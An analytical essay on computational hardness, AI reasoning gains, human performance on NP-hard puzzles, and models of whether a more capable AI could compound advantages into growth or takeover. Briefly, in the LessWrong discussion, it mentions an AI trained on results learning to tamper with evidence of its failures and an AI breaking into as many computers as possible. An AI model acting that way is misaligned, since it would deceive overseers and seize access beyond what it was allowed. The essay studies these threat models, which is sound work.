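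If failures come from random slips, extra computation can remove them. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They used a cheap model, gave it the rule for choosing moves, and asked for one move at a time. For each move they kept sampling until one answer led the others by several votes. If the model picks the right move 99 per cent of the time and its wrong answers to a given move are all the same, it finishes the tower about a third of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 99 per cent of the time with a lead of four. A little extra thinking helps this much only because the researchers had already divided the task into steps that can be decided by voting.

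### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer, and reported several in July 2025. In one, the model has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has, but the prompt also includes an irrelevant probability that the apple is of a certain variety. Claude models tried to use this detail more often the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring it, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's solution where a simpler one would do.

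In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. They relied on hours of study when they reasoned briefly, but some shifted towards plausible but less useful clues, such as sleep and stress, when they reasoned for longer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. They also don't contradict the gains from longer thinking in mathematics and programming, where a wrong line of thought usually leads to a contradiction or a failed test. The grades task is closer to ordinary planning because it has many facts that might matter, and a model can't tell from its reasoning alone which ones do.

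### Tests on planning and NP-hard problems

In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, with which pet and which drink. With h houses and a kinds of attribute, there are (h!)ᵃ possible arrangements, and the general problem is NP-hard. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues tested models on 1,000 such puzzles in early 2025.

| Possible arrangements | Llama 3.1 405B (no reasoning training) | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
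|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 81.3% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 to a million | 22.5% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| A million to 10 billion | 1.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% |
| Over 10 billion | 0% | 28.5% | 42.5% |

Llama does about as well on puzzles with 216 possible arrangements (3 houses with 3 attributes each) as o1 does on puzzles with 200 million (5 houses with 4 attributes each). Reasoning therefore extended the models' reach by a factor of about a million if puzzle size is measured in arrangements, but only about two if it is measured by multiplying houses by attributes.

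Other tests show the same decline at different sizes. NPPC, a 2025 benchmark, generates instances of 25 NP-complete problems, and making them large enough reduces the accuracy of any model tested to below 10 per cent. Rishi Hazra and colleagues found that models did worst on random satisfiability formulas near the threshold where Davis–Putnam solvers also slow down, though DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell less than that of the others.

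Scores on planning problems have gone out of date quickly. In September 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version of o1 on rearranging stacks of blocks. The model solved 97.8 per cent of problems with three to five blocks, but only 23.6 per cent of those with six to twenty. A conventional planning program solved every problem, in about a quarter of a second each. When the researchers replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones, the model's score on the small problems fell to 52.8 per cent. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many competition planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known planner. Renaming everything in the tasks still lowered GPT-5's score, but it doesn't affect LAMA.

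None of these models had access to a solver. An agent that can run code can translate a logic puzzle into a formula and give it to a SAT solver, which handles far larger puzzles than any model can reason through in words. The model then only has to translate the puzzle, and the solver's limits determine which puzzles the agent can solve.

### Four thousand open problems

The proof language Lean gives models a nearly perfect checker for very hard mathematics. OpenAI has used it to apply far more thinking compute than the 2024 curves covered. In August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000 but didn't disclose how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve.

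The following month, OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down (Conover 2026, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The agents proved that the equations can. This took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI's figures in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison 2026). That many tokens would cost $6.5 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

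The October release, which included the Unique Games theorem, used much less compute per result. Its 372 groups of results came from about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which is a yield of about 9 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

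Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at the collection more closely:

- OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of those it tried. It solved special cases of another 27 per cent.
- 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.
- Only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs.
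- Three hours of ChatGPT Pro is very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

The three-hour average leaves out failed attempts. If those took as long as the successful ones, the total is about 32 hours per result. There are also some large exceptions to the average. For example, OpenAI said that a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more compute.

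By these estimates, the Navier–Stokes proof took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result. This comparison can't establish a rate of return, because the problems were different and nobody has published success rates for the same open problems at several budgets. A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI comes closer to a controlled test. It gives an agent one attempt at each open conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and counts the failures.

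Still, the release is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra thinking helps only slightly. A few hundred dollars' worth of thinking settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. The release also fits the mixture of chances described above, in which most problems are very unlikely to be solved at that budget and a minority are very likely to be.

### Time horizons compare models

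For the most quoted measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, the evaluation group METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert, not by how long a model thinks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. For its estimates in early 2026, METR (2026) used about 230 tasks and typically let each model try each task eight times.

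In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR updated the plot by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

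These figures compare successive models, which differ in size, data and training as well as in how long they think, so they don't show what one model gains from more time. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model worked for 12 hours. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of how much written reasoning contributes. Without any written reasoning, models like GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. Its tasks differed from METR's, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable.

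METR's estimates from before the update were also imprecise for the best models, because few tasks were long enough to test them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Real work may be harder than the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's reports on AI doing internal research tasks. At 80 per cent reliability, the METR-style figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the METR-style figures were estimated from an index of other benchmarks.

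### Plans that nobody can check quickly

Nearly every experiment in this section checked answers with an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker. Much of the training did too, since reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

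METR's November tests included a few such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are only two tasks, and they measure what models can do now, not how much the models would improve with more time.

Simple arithmetic suggests that weak judgement limits the gain from drafting more plans. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 plans for a negotiation, their true quality is normally distributed, and the AI picks the one it scores highest. With perfect judgement, the chosen plan would be 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with true quality, it would be about 1.0 above, slightly less than a perfect judge would get from four plans. Drafting a million plans would add only another half a standard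 deviation. Improving the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the gain from the original 1,000.

Real results could be worse than this, because a long search also finds plans that the judge mistakenly rates highly. Snell and colleagues saw signs of this even in school mathematics, where heavy search guided by a scoring model sometimes lowered accuracy on easy problems. Nobody has plotted performance against thinking compute for real negotiations or military campaigns, where each point would take months to score.

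## Experiments with people on hard problems and the gap to machines

If P and NP differ, neither people nor computers can quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, but their performance on such problems can still differ widely. Psychologists have tested people on small instances of several of these problems. A computer can find the best solution to each instance, so the experiments measure how far people's solutions fall short of it.

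### Tours drawn by eye

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people up to five minutes to draw the shortest closed tour through a pattern of points. Forty-five people worked on 10-point patterns and 20 people on 20-point patterns. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) compares the results with simple heuristics. The nearest-neighbour method always goes to the closest unvisited point. Cheapest insertion starts with the outline of the pattern, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points, and repeatedly adds the inner point that lengthens the tour least. The table shows how much longer the tours were than the shortest possible tour.

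| | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| People, best in the group | 0% | 1.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, average over starting points | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| Nearest neighbour, best starting point | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Cheapest insertion | 0.9% | 4.1% |

At both problem sizes, the average person did worse than cheapest insertion, a method that fits in a few lines of code. The best human tours beat the heuristics, and MacGregor and Ormerod emphasized that result.

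People seem to use the outline too. In 449 of 455 tours they visited the outer points in order around the outline, and only 11 tours crossed themselves. The shortest tour on a flat map always visits the outer points in order and never needs to cross itself. MacGregor and colleagues propose a model in which a person travels around the outline and turns inwards to visit an inner point if that point is closer to the current stretch of the outline than to any other. *It looks easy! Heuristics for combinatorial optimization problems* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2006) found that people drew longer tours when the experiment prevented them from following the outline.

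People may also group the points into clusters and deal with one cluster at a time. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) describes an experiment in which people marked clusters in a pattern of points and separately drew a tour of it. In 52 per cent of trials, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly.

Dry, Lee and colleagues tested 40 people on patterns of 10 to 120 points in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. The average excess over the shortest possible tour levelled off at about 11 per cent beyond 70 points. Time grew almost in proportion to the number of points, at about 1.7 seconds each, with roughly one second spent deciding and the rest drawing. People therefore can't have compared more than a tiny fraction of the possible tours.

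If both patterns continued, a person would need 39 hours to draw a tour of the 81,998 Korean bars, and that tour would take about 20 days longer to walk than the shortest one. In an hour, Helsgaun's program found a tour within 0.09 per cent of the shortest.

In the largest study, *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 million tours of 10 to 24 points from 1,107 people. The tours were about 10 per cent too long on average, which is worse than in 1996. One possible reason is that people drew about 18,000 tours each and probably took less care over each one.

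Two people's tours of the same pattern shared about half their legs, while a person's tour shared 58 per cent of its legs with the shortest possible tour. Among models not trained on human tours, the most human-like results came from a neural network that was trained on optimal tours and by trial and error, and that kept the shortest of 100 attempts. This fits the idea that people combine learned judgement with some search, but a model can produce tours like people's without working the way they do.

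### Knapsacks and yes-or-no puzzles

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items each. Participants had two attempts at each problem and four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer the total value of their chosen items came to the maximum. They found the best set in 37 per cent of attempts, whereas trial and error would have found it in about 10 per cent. On average, their sets were worth 97.4 per cent of the maximum, compared with 85.3 per cent for a knapsack filled at random.

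Most people began with a greedy method, taking the items with the most value per kilogram first. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, item A weighs 6 and is worth $90, and items B and C weigh 5 and are worth $70 each. The greedy method takes A and has no room for B or C, but B and C together are worth $140. Someone who puts B in first and then continues greedily will find the best set. The more items a person had to put in this way before the greedy method would work, the less often people found the best set.

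On the problems where the fewest people found the best set, people's answers were closest in value to the best set. An answer close to the best can therefore be easy to find even when the best answer is hard to find, as approximation theorems also show.

Participants worked for nearly three minutes on average, but they had usually stopped making gains long before that. *Not so smart?* used the same eight problems to test "smart" drugs, which made people try harder but lowered the quality of their effort.

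In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) asked whether the features that make an instance hard for computers also make it hard for people. One group judged whether 20 cities could be toured within a given length, and another judged whether a formula with five variables was satisfiable. The researchers compared both with an earlier experiment on six-item knapsacks. People were right 83 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

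In all three tasks, people made more mistakes on instances near the threshold between solvable and unsolvable, where computer solvers also slow down. They also did worse when the target was close to the best possible value. If the shortest tour is 100 kilometres, it is harder to tell whether one under 101 exists than one under 130. This closeness accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between tour instances and 47 per cent between knapsacks, but only 17 per cent between formulas.

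These results are good evidence that people and computers find the same instances difficult, but not that they can handle instances of the same size. Five variables have only 32 possible settings, and the formulas near the threshold had 24 clauses. A computer can check every clause under every setting in less than a millionth of a second, while people took about a minute per formula.

How a problem is presented also affects how well people solve it. Few people could draw a good tour from a table of distances, but a solver does equally well with a table or a map. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that presentation affected how well language models solved NP-hard problems too.

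### Planning ahead in a game

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. It has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. They fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, looks ahead along the most promising lines, and sometimes overlooks a feature.

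Thirty people played for five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. In the model, 36 of these points come from looking further ahead and 46 from overlooking less. Estimated planning depth rose by about one move, to around six, although the model probably overstates depth because it often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Data from 1,000 users of a phone app also showed deeper planning and fewer oversights with practice.

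Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they looked slightly further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. The chess engine Komodo Dragon, by contrast, gained about 100 points when its time rose from one second to four. The human sample was small, but a gain of that size would probably have shown up.

The experimenters also built stronger opponents from their model of people by doubling the size of its search, halving its random errors, halving its oversights, or combining these changes. Some of the resulting programs outranked the best human players. These programs used essentially the same method as the model of people, so one player can be much stronger than another without overcoming computational hardness.

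People search very little compared with game engines. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports that the model of experienced players extends its search tree about 636 times for a typical move. Chess engines examine millions of positions a second. People new to a game seem to look ahead even less than experienced players. However, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that players spend longer on positions where extra thought is more valuable.

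### The tractable cognition thesis

Some philosophers and psychologists use computational hardness to rule out theories of the mind. Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that a brain has limited time and hardware, so a theory can't be right if it requires people to solve an intractable problem in everyday life. For example, a theory that people always choose the best possible plan fails this test. Iris van Rooij developed the idea in 2008 under the name *tractable cognition thesis*.

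Under one version of the thesis, the mind can compute only what a computer can compute in polynomial time. Van Rooij considered this too strict and proposed allowing exponential time if the exponent depends only on a feature of the problem that stays small in practice. Placing shops on a narrow grid is an example, because the work grows exponentially with the grid's width but only in proportion to its length.

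Van Rooij argued that the common reply to intractability, that people use heuristics instead of solving the problem exactly, leaves the theory unfinished. Approximating the best answer can be intractable too, so the theory still has to specify what the heuristic computes and on which inputs it works.

If the thesis is right, the tasks that people reliably do well must have structure that a limited brain can exploit, or tolerate rough answers. This counts against the premise that most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in the relevant sense. But it applies only to tasks people already manage. People may avoid many useful tasks because no brain can do them, and machines may be able to do some of them.

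### What a shared limit allows

*Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review of human decision-making, predicts that people will solve only problem instances that require no more time and memory than they have. Machines are limited in the same way, but their limits can be much higher.

A machine a million times as fast as a person, using the same method, could handle 100 times as many items if the work grows as n³, but only 20 more if it grows as 2ⁿ (see the table in the first section). Twenty more items would be a large gain for the people in these experiments, who were working near their limits with 5 to 20 items, though a small one for a planner who already manages 100. If a person can just manage 12 items, the machine could manage 32. People took a minute on formulas with five variables. In that time, a computer that tries every setting, at a billion clause checks a second, could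 deal with 28 variables. Better methods, such as survey propagation, can handle many more variables on some formulas.

The true speed advantage of machines over people depends on the task. It is far more than a millionfold on puzzles that people work through one step at a time. It is smaller on tasks that rely on vision, where the brain processes a great deal at once, and this may be part of why people draw tours so much better than they solve formulas. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain, which is roughly what one modern AI chip can perform.

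### Better heuristics and the room for them

Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would not stop machines from defeating humanity. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that the machines would merely need to be smarter than us and have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" through evolution. A contest between two limited planners depends on which is better, and neither has to be close to perfect.

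Gwern also compares people with other animals. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. The returns to extra neurons seem to diminish, since a cat has 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is still not especially good at catching mice. Yet people have remade the Earth while facing the same hard problems as other animals. The comparison doesn't isolate thinking power, however. Elephants have about 267 billion neurons, and much of human power comes from language and knowledge accumulated over many generations.

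The opposing argument is that better heuristics can't help much where people already come close to the best possible result. A perfect planner would have improved the average knapsack by only 2.7 per cent and shortened the average tour in the study by Yan and colleagues by about 9 per cent. On the 1996 tours, how well a person did on one pattern hardly predicted how well they did on another, so even differences in skill between people had little effect.

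A randomly filled knapsack already has 85.3 per cent of the best possible value, so people achieved only about 82 per cent of the possible improvement over random filling. They failed to find the best set in nearly two-thirds of attempts.

The argument that little room remains fits tasks with these features:

- The score has a known ceiling, and people are close to it.
- A nearly optimal answer is almost as useful as the optimal one.
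- The problem is small or easy to picture, or the people an AI would compete with already have good software for it, as they do for delivery tours.

Planning one van's route and packing a suitcase usually fit this description. Aaronson's argument fits chess and Go, where the best programs play far better than the best people. It also fits tasks that need an exact answer, such as finding a proof or a flaw in a cipher, and tasks with too many interacting parts for a person to keep in mind.

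In negotiation, politics and war, nobody knows what the best possible play is, so nobody can measure how far people are from it. Experts have stopped improving, but that is weak evidence that they are close. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of Go moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat the leading professionals and players could learn from programs.

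### Memory, copies and parallel work

Complexity classes group problems by how the work grows with problem size, so they leave out several practical differences between people and machines, including memory. Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that an exact table-based method for one of their knapsack problems would need about 109 bits of working memory, which is many times what a person has but trivial for a computer. Participants who found the best set of items also didn't seem to realize it was the best.

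Another difference, Gwern notes, is that each new Go champion needs rare talent and many years of training, while anyone with the files can copy a trained program to another computer. If one copy learns a better method, its owner can give that method to all the others.

Many copies of a program can also try the same problem and keep the best answer. In the 1996 experiment, the average person's 10-point tour was 3.8 per cent too long, but the best tour from the 45 people was always the shortest possible. As with language models, this approach requires a reliable way to pick out the best answer. The attempts also have to differ, but copies of one program may repeat the same mistake.

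If a million copies divide up a single search that grows as 2ⁿ, they can handle 20 more items than one copy could, the same gain as from one machine a million times as fast. They could instead work on a million separate problems, each as large as one copy could solve alone. Hardness limits the size of each problem but not the number of problems they can solve at once, so a large organization with many moderate-sized decisions to make could benefit from every copy.

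## Models of how better solutions turn into growth and power

The last two premises in Gwern's reconstruction are that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly greater reward, and that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run. Hardness theorems don't bear on either premise, so writers on both sides have turned to small mathematical models. The answer in each model depends heavily on what a planner can do with a gain.

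### Naam's chain of designers

In Naam's growth model, an AI uses its intelligence to design a better AI, which can then design a better one still. In the original version of his essay, which Gwern quotes, Naam assumed that designing intelligence is an N² problem, so a mind twice as capable takes four times as much work to design. He concluded that an AI twice as capable as the whole team that built it could design only an AI 70 per cent as capable as itself.

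The figure probably comes from a square root. If a team of ability 1 can design an AI of ability 1, then an AI of ability 2 can do twice the work and design one of ability √2, or 1.41, which is 71 per cent of 2. But by that rule the team could never have built the AI of ability 2. Gwern objects more simply that an AI can always produce an equally capable successor by copying its own files.

Naam changed the example in the version on his own site. There the AI designs a successor 40 per cent more capable than itself, the successor manages a further 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking, adding up to one doubling in total. These numbers fit the rule behind a graph by one of his readers. Under that rule, designing a mind takes work equal to the square of its ability, and the work a designer does per generation is proportional to its own ability. A designer of ability 1 can produce a mind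 of ability 2, which takes 4 units of work, so a designer of ability I does 4I units and produces a successor of ability √(4I), or 2√I. Starting from 2, the sequence runs 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4.

Even this ceiling is high, since an AI that reached it would be four times as good at AI research as the entire organization that built the first AI. Gwern points out that the writers who predicted an intelligence explosion never required endless growth, only growth that ends well above human ability. The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. If ability I takes Iᵏ units of work, the ceiling is 2^(k/(k − 1)), which is 2.8 for k = 3, 8 for k = 1.5, and 2,048 for k = 1.1.

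### Building on earlier work

Naam's ceiling comes from assuming both that every generation has the same time and hardware and that each starts from scratch, without building on earlier designs. One could instead assume that each AI adds its work to the total so far, and that ability is the square root of that total.

| Generation of AI | Ability if each starts from nothing | Ability if each builds on earlier work |
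|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 17.8 |

A continuous version covers other exponents. Suppose reaching ability I takes Iᵏ units of work in total, and an AI of ability I does cI units of work per year, for some constant c. The total work done grows at a rate of k × I^(k−1) × dI/dt. Setting this equal to cI gives dI/dt = (c/k) × I^(2−k).

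- If k is 1, ability grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth.
- If k is 2, the rate is constant and ability grows linearly.
- If k is 3, ability grows as the square root of time.
- If the work grows exponentially with ability, ability grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

Growth slows as the problem gets harder, but it never converges. Physical limits, rather than the problem's difficulty alone, would eventually stop it.

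Ability also has no ceiling if the time is not fixed. If each AI starts from scratch but works for as long as it needs, with k = 2 the first doubling takes one period, the second takes two and the third takes four, so ability again grows linearly. Gwern's other main reply is that an AI can acquire more hardware. If computing power doubles with each generation under Naam's own rule, ability does too. Naam had said that his curves left out new hardware added over time.

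Even with these corrections, the model doesn't produce the sudden takeoff that Naam argued against. With k = 2 and fixed hardware, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The dispute is therefore about the value of k and the supply of hardware. Naam notes that Intel uses better chips to design better chips, yet the time its chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. This example doesn't settle either question, because the model gives a constant doubling time if k is 1, but also if k is higher and the company keeps adding people and money.

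Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews economic models in which progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and A is the efficiency of AI software. The models represent difficulty with two parameters, λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β, which is higher if new ideas get harder to find. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows with A and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes the same two possibilities, in which doublings of software efficiency come either faster and faster or slower and slower.

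Ord's own argument is that equations like these can reach infinity on a finite date only because they let improvements feed back instantly. If each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any finite date, however large each improvement is. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord thinks a plausible path is exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration, exponential growth at machine speed and then a plateau. He adds that even research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, which could itself be dangerous. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he didn't rule one out.

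Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for explosive growth rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Naam's case against explosive growth has the same weakness. Ord shows that growth over any limited range can't prove whether an explosion will follow, so measurements may not settle the question soon.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a different argument for small rewards in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people at software, hacking and parts of science. These jobs have what they call short-term goals, because others can judge a bridge design or a program on its own merits. But nobody can confidently judge a strategy to make a company as valuable as possible in ten years until the company has tried it.

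Barak and Edelman argue that better thinking brings smaller returns as the horizon lengthens, because the world is chaotic. Complex weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin for the next few days, but the margin shrinks further ahead. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Starting data that are a thousand times as accurate then extend the forecast by 20 days, and data that are a million times as accurate extend it by 40. Neither improvement helps much in planning the next decade.

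Readers debated this on the forum LessWrong, under the version titled *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*. One objected that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, can keep growing for a very long time, so a planner can aim to accumulate them without predicting the details. Barak replied that such trends are the predictable part of the future and that fairly simple rules capture them. Another reader suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make short-term plans instead, such as breaking into as many computers as possible.

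That last reply weakens the argument most. A planner doesn't need to predict ten years ahead if it can act, see what happens and plan again. Chess engines win long games this way, without working out the whole game at the start. Chaos limits such a planner only when an early decision is hard to reverse and its consequences take years to appear.

### Test scores of Swedish executives

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about people. They compare occupations by average score on Swedish army entrance tests, using figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017).

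| Swedish men | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

They reason that if processing information quickly were what mattered most for leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But the test uses a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the highest possible score is only two standard deviations above average, and no occupation could have reached three.

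Selection on other qualities would also lower executives' average test score. Suppose boards pick the most suitable person in every thousand, and suitability correlates with test scores at 0.25. The people they pick would be 3.4 standard deviations above average in suitability but only 0.84 in test scores, almost exactly the figure for large companies. In this model a higher score helps at every level, even though most top scorers never become executives.

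Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, combined cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at age 18. Heads of large Swedish companies were in the top 5 per cent on these combined traits but the top 0.2 per cent in pay, and the traits explained less than a quarter of their extra pay. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that a large company often has more than a hundred people who outscore its chief executive. But a later version of Adams and colleagues' paper found a nearly linear relation between traits and executives' pay, which gives no sign that returns run out within the human range.

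The data therefore support the claim that leadership takes much more than a high test score. They are only weak evidence that a far more capable planner would gain little, because every executive in the sample is human. The executives' high pay is slight evidence against that conclusion, since it may reflect how much small improvements in decisions are worth when they affect a whole company.

### People with AI assistants as the rival

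Barak and Edelman's most useful point is that an AI would be competing against people with AI tools of their own, so comparing it with unaided people is unfair. They picture two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI could take control only if it could beat people with such help. For example, software that finds security flaws would help defenders fix them as well as help attackers exploit them.

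Chess shows one way such partnerships can develop. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines beat engines alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would now add nothing. A person who follows the engine plays as well as the engine, so the team falls behind only if the person overrules good advice or takes too long to approve it.

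How much people lose by staying in charge therefore depends on how easily they can check a plan. The length of a delivery tour is easy to check. Barak and Edelman give a harder example, a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies, so the human partner has to trust the engine or give up the advantage. They doubt that such plans are worth much outside games, because the world is too unpredictable.

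Some LessWrong readers questioned whether the assistants would be dependable, since an AI trained on results may learn to tamper with the evidence of its failures. One reader asked how easily a person with an AI adviser might turn into an AI with a human attached. Another thought that people with AI advisers could beat an equally capable AI because others would trust them more. *Foom & Doom 1* argues, by contrast, that future AIs will build companies without human help, just as people went to the moon without help from angels.

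According to a note on the LessWrong version, the essay's views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's. Barak later joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, and argued in a 2025 blog post that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

### Advantages that compound

Gwern answers the last premise by arguing that small gains accumulate, and one of his examples is an investor who does 1 per cent better than others each year. Suppose two funds start with $10 billion each, and one earns 5 per cent a year while the other earns 6. After 40 years they hold $70.4 billion and $102.9 billion. The better fund is $32.5 billion ahead but only 46 per cent larger. It would take 243 years from the start to become ten times as large as the other.

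Small gains build into a large lead much sooner when cycles are faster. A planner that gains 1 per cent on its rivals every week, compounded, is ten times as far along as they are after about four and a half years. Gains also multiply across the factors that determine success. If a project's value is the product of ten factors, a team that is 10 per cent better at each will produce 2.6 times the value.

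Rivals can stop the compounding by copying. The programmer geohot (2023), in *There is no hard takeoff*, asks why nobody has taken over the economy by training a huge model to predict share prices. He answers that every hedge fund is already trying, so a model would also have to predict all the other computers in the market. If rivals match each year's gain three years later, the better fund's lead in the example settles at just under 3 per cent.

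### Contests for the whole prize

A contest can immediately turn a small advantage into a large reward. Suppose two firms bid for a contract that goes to the lower bidder, and better planning lowers one firm's costs by 1 per cent. Each firm bids its estimated cost, which includes some random error.

| Typical error in each bid | Chance that the better planner wins |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 76% |
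| 5% | 56% |

The planner with the 1 per cent advantage wins nearly every contract when luck plays a small part. If luck plays a large part, a single contract is close to a coin toss, but the better planner still has an 87 per cent chance of winning most of 101 contracts. Repetition has the same effect in chess, where an engine with a large rating lead is almost certain to win a match.

The loser of a power struggle, unlike the loser of a tender, may be unable to try again. In a simple model, two sides each stake one unit of resources per round until one side has nothing left. The better planner has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round. If the two sides start with n units between them and the better planner holds a of these, its chance of winning everything is (1 − rᵃ)/(1 − rⁿ), where r is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

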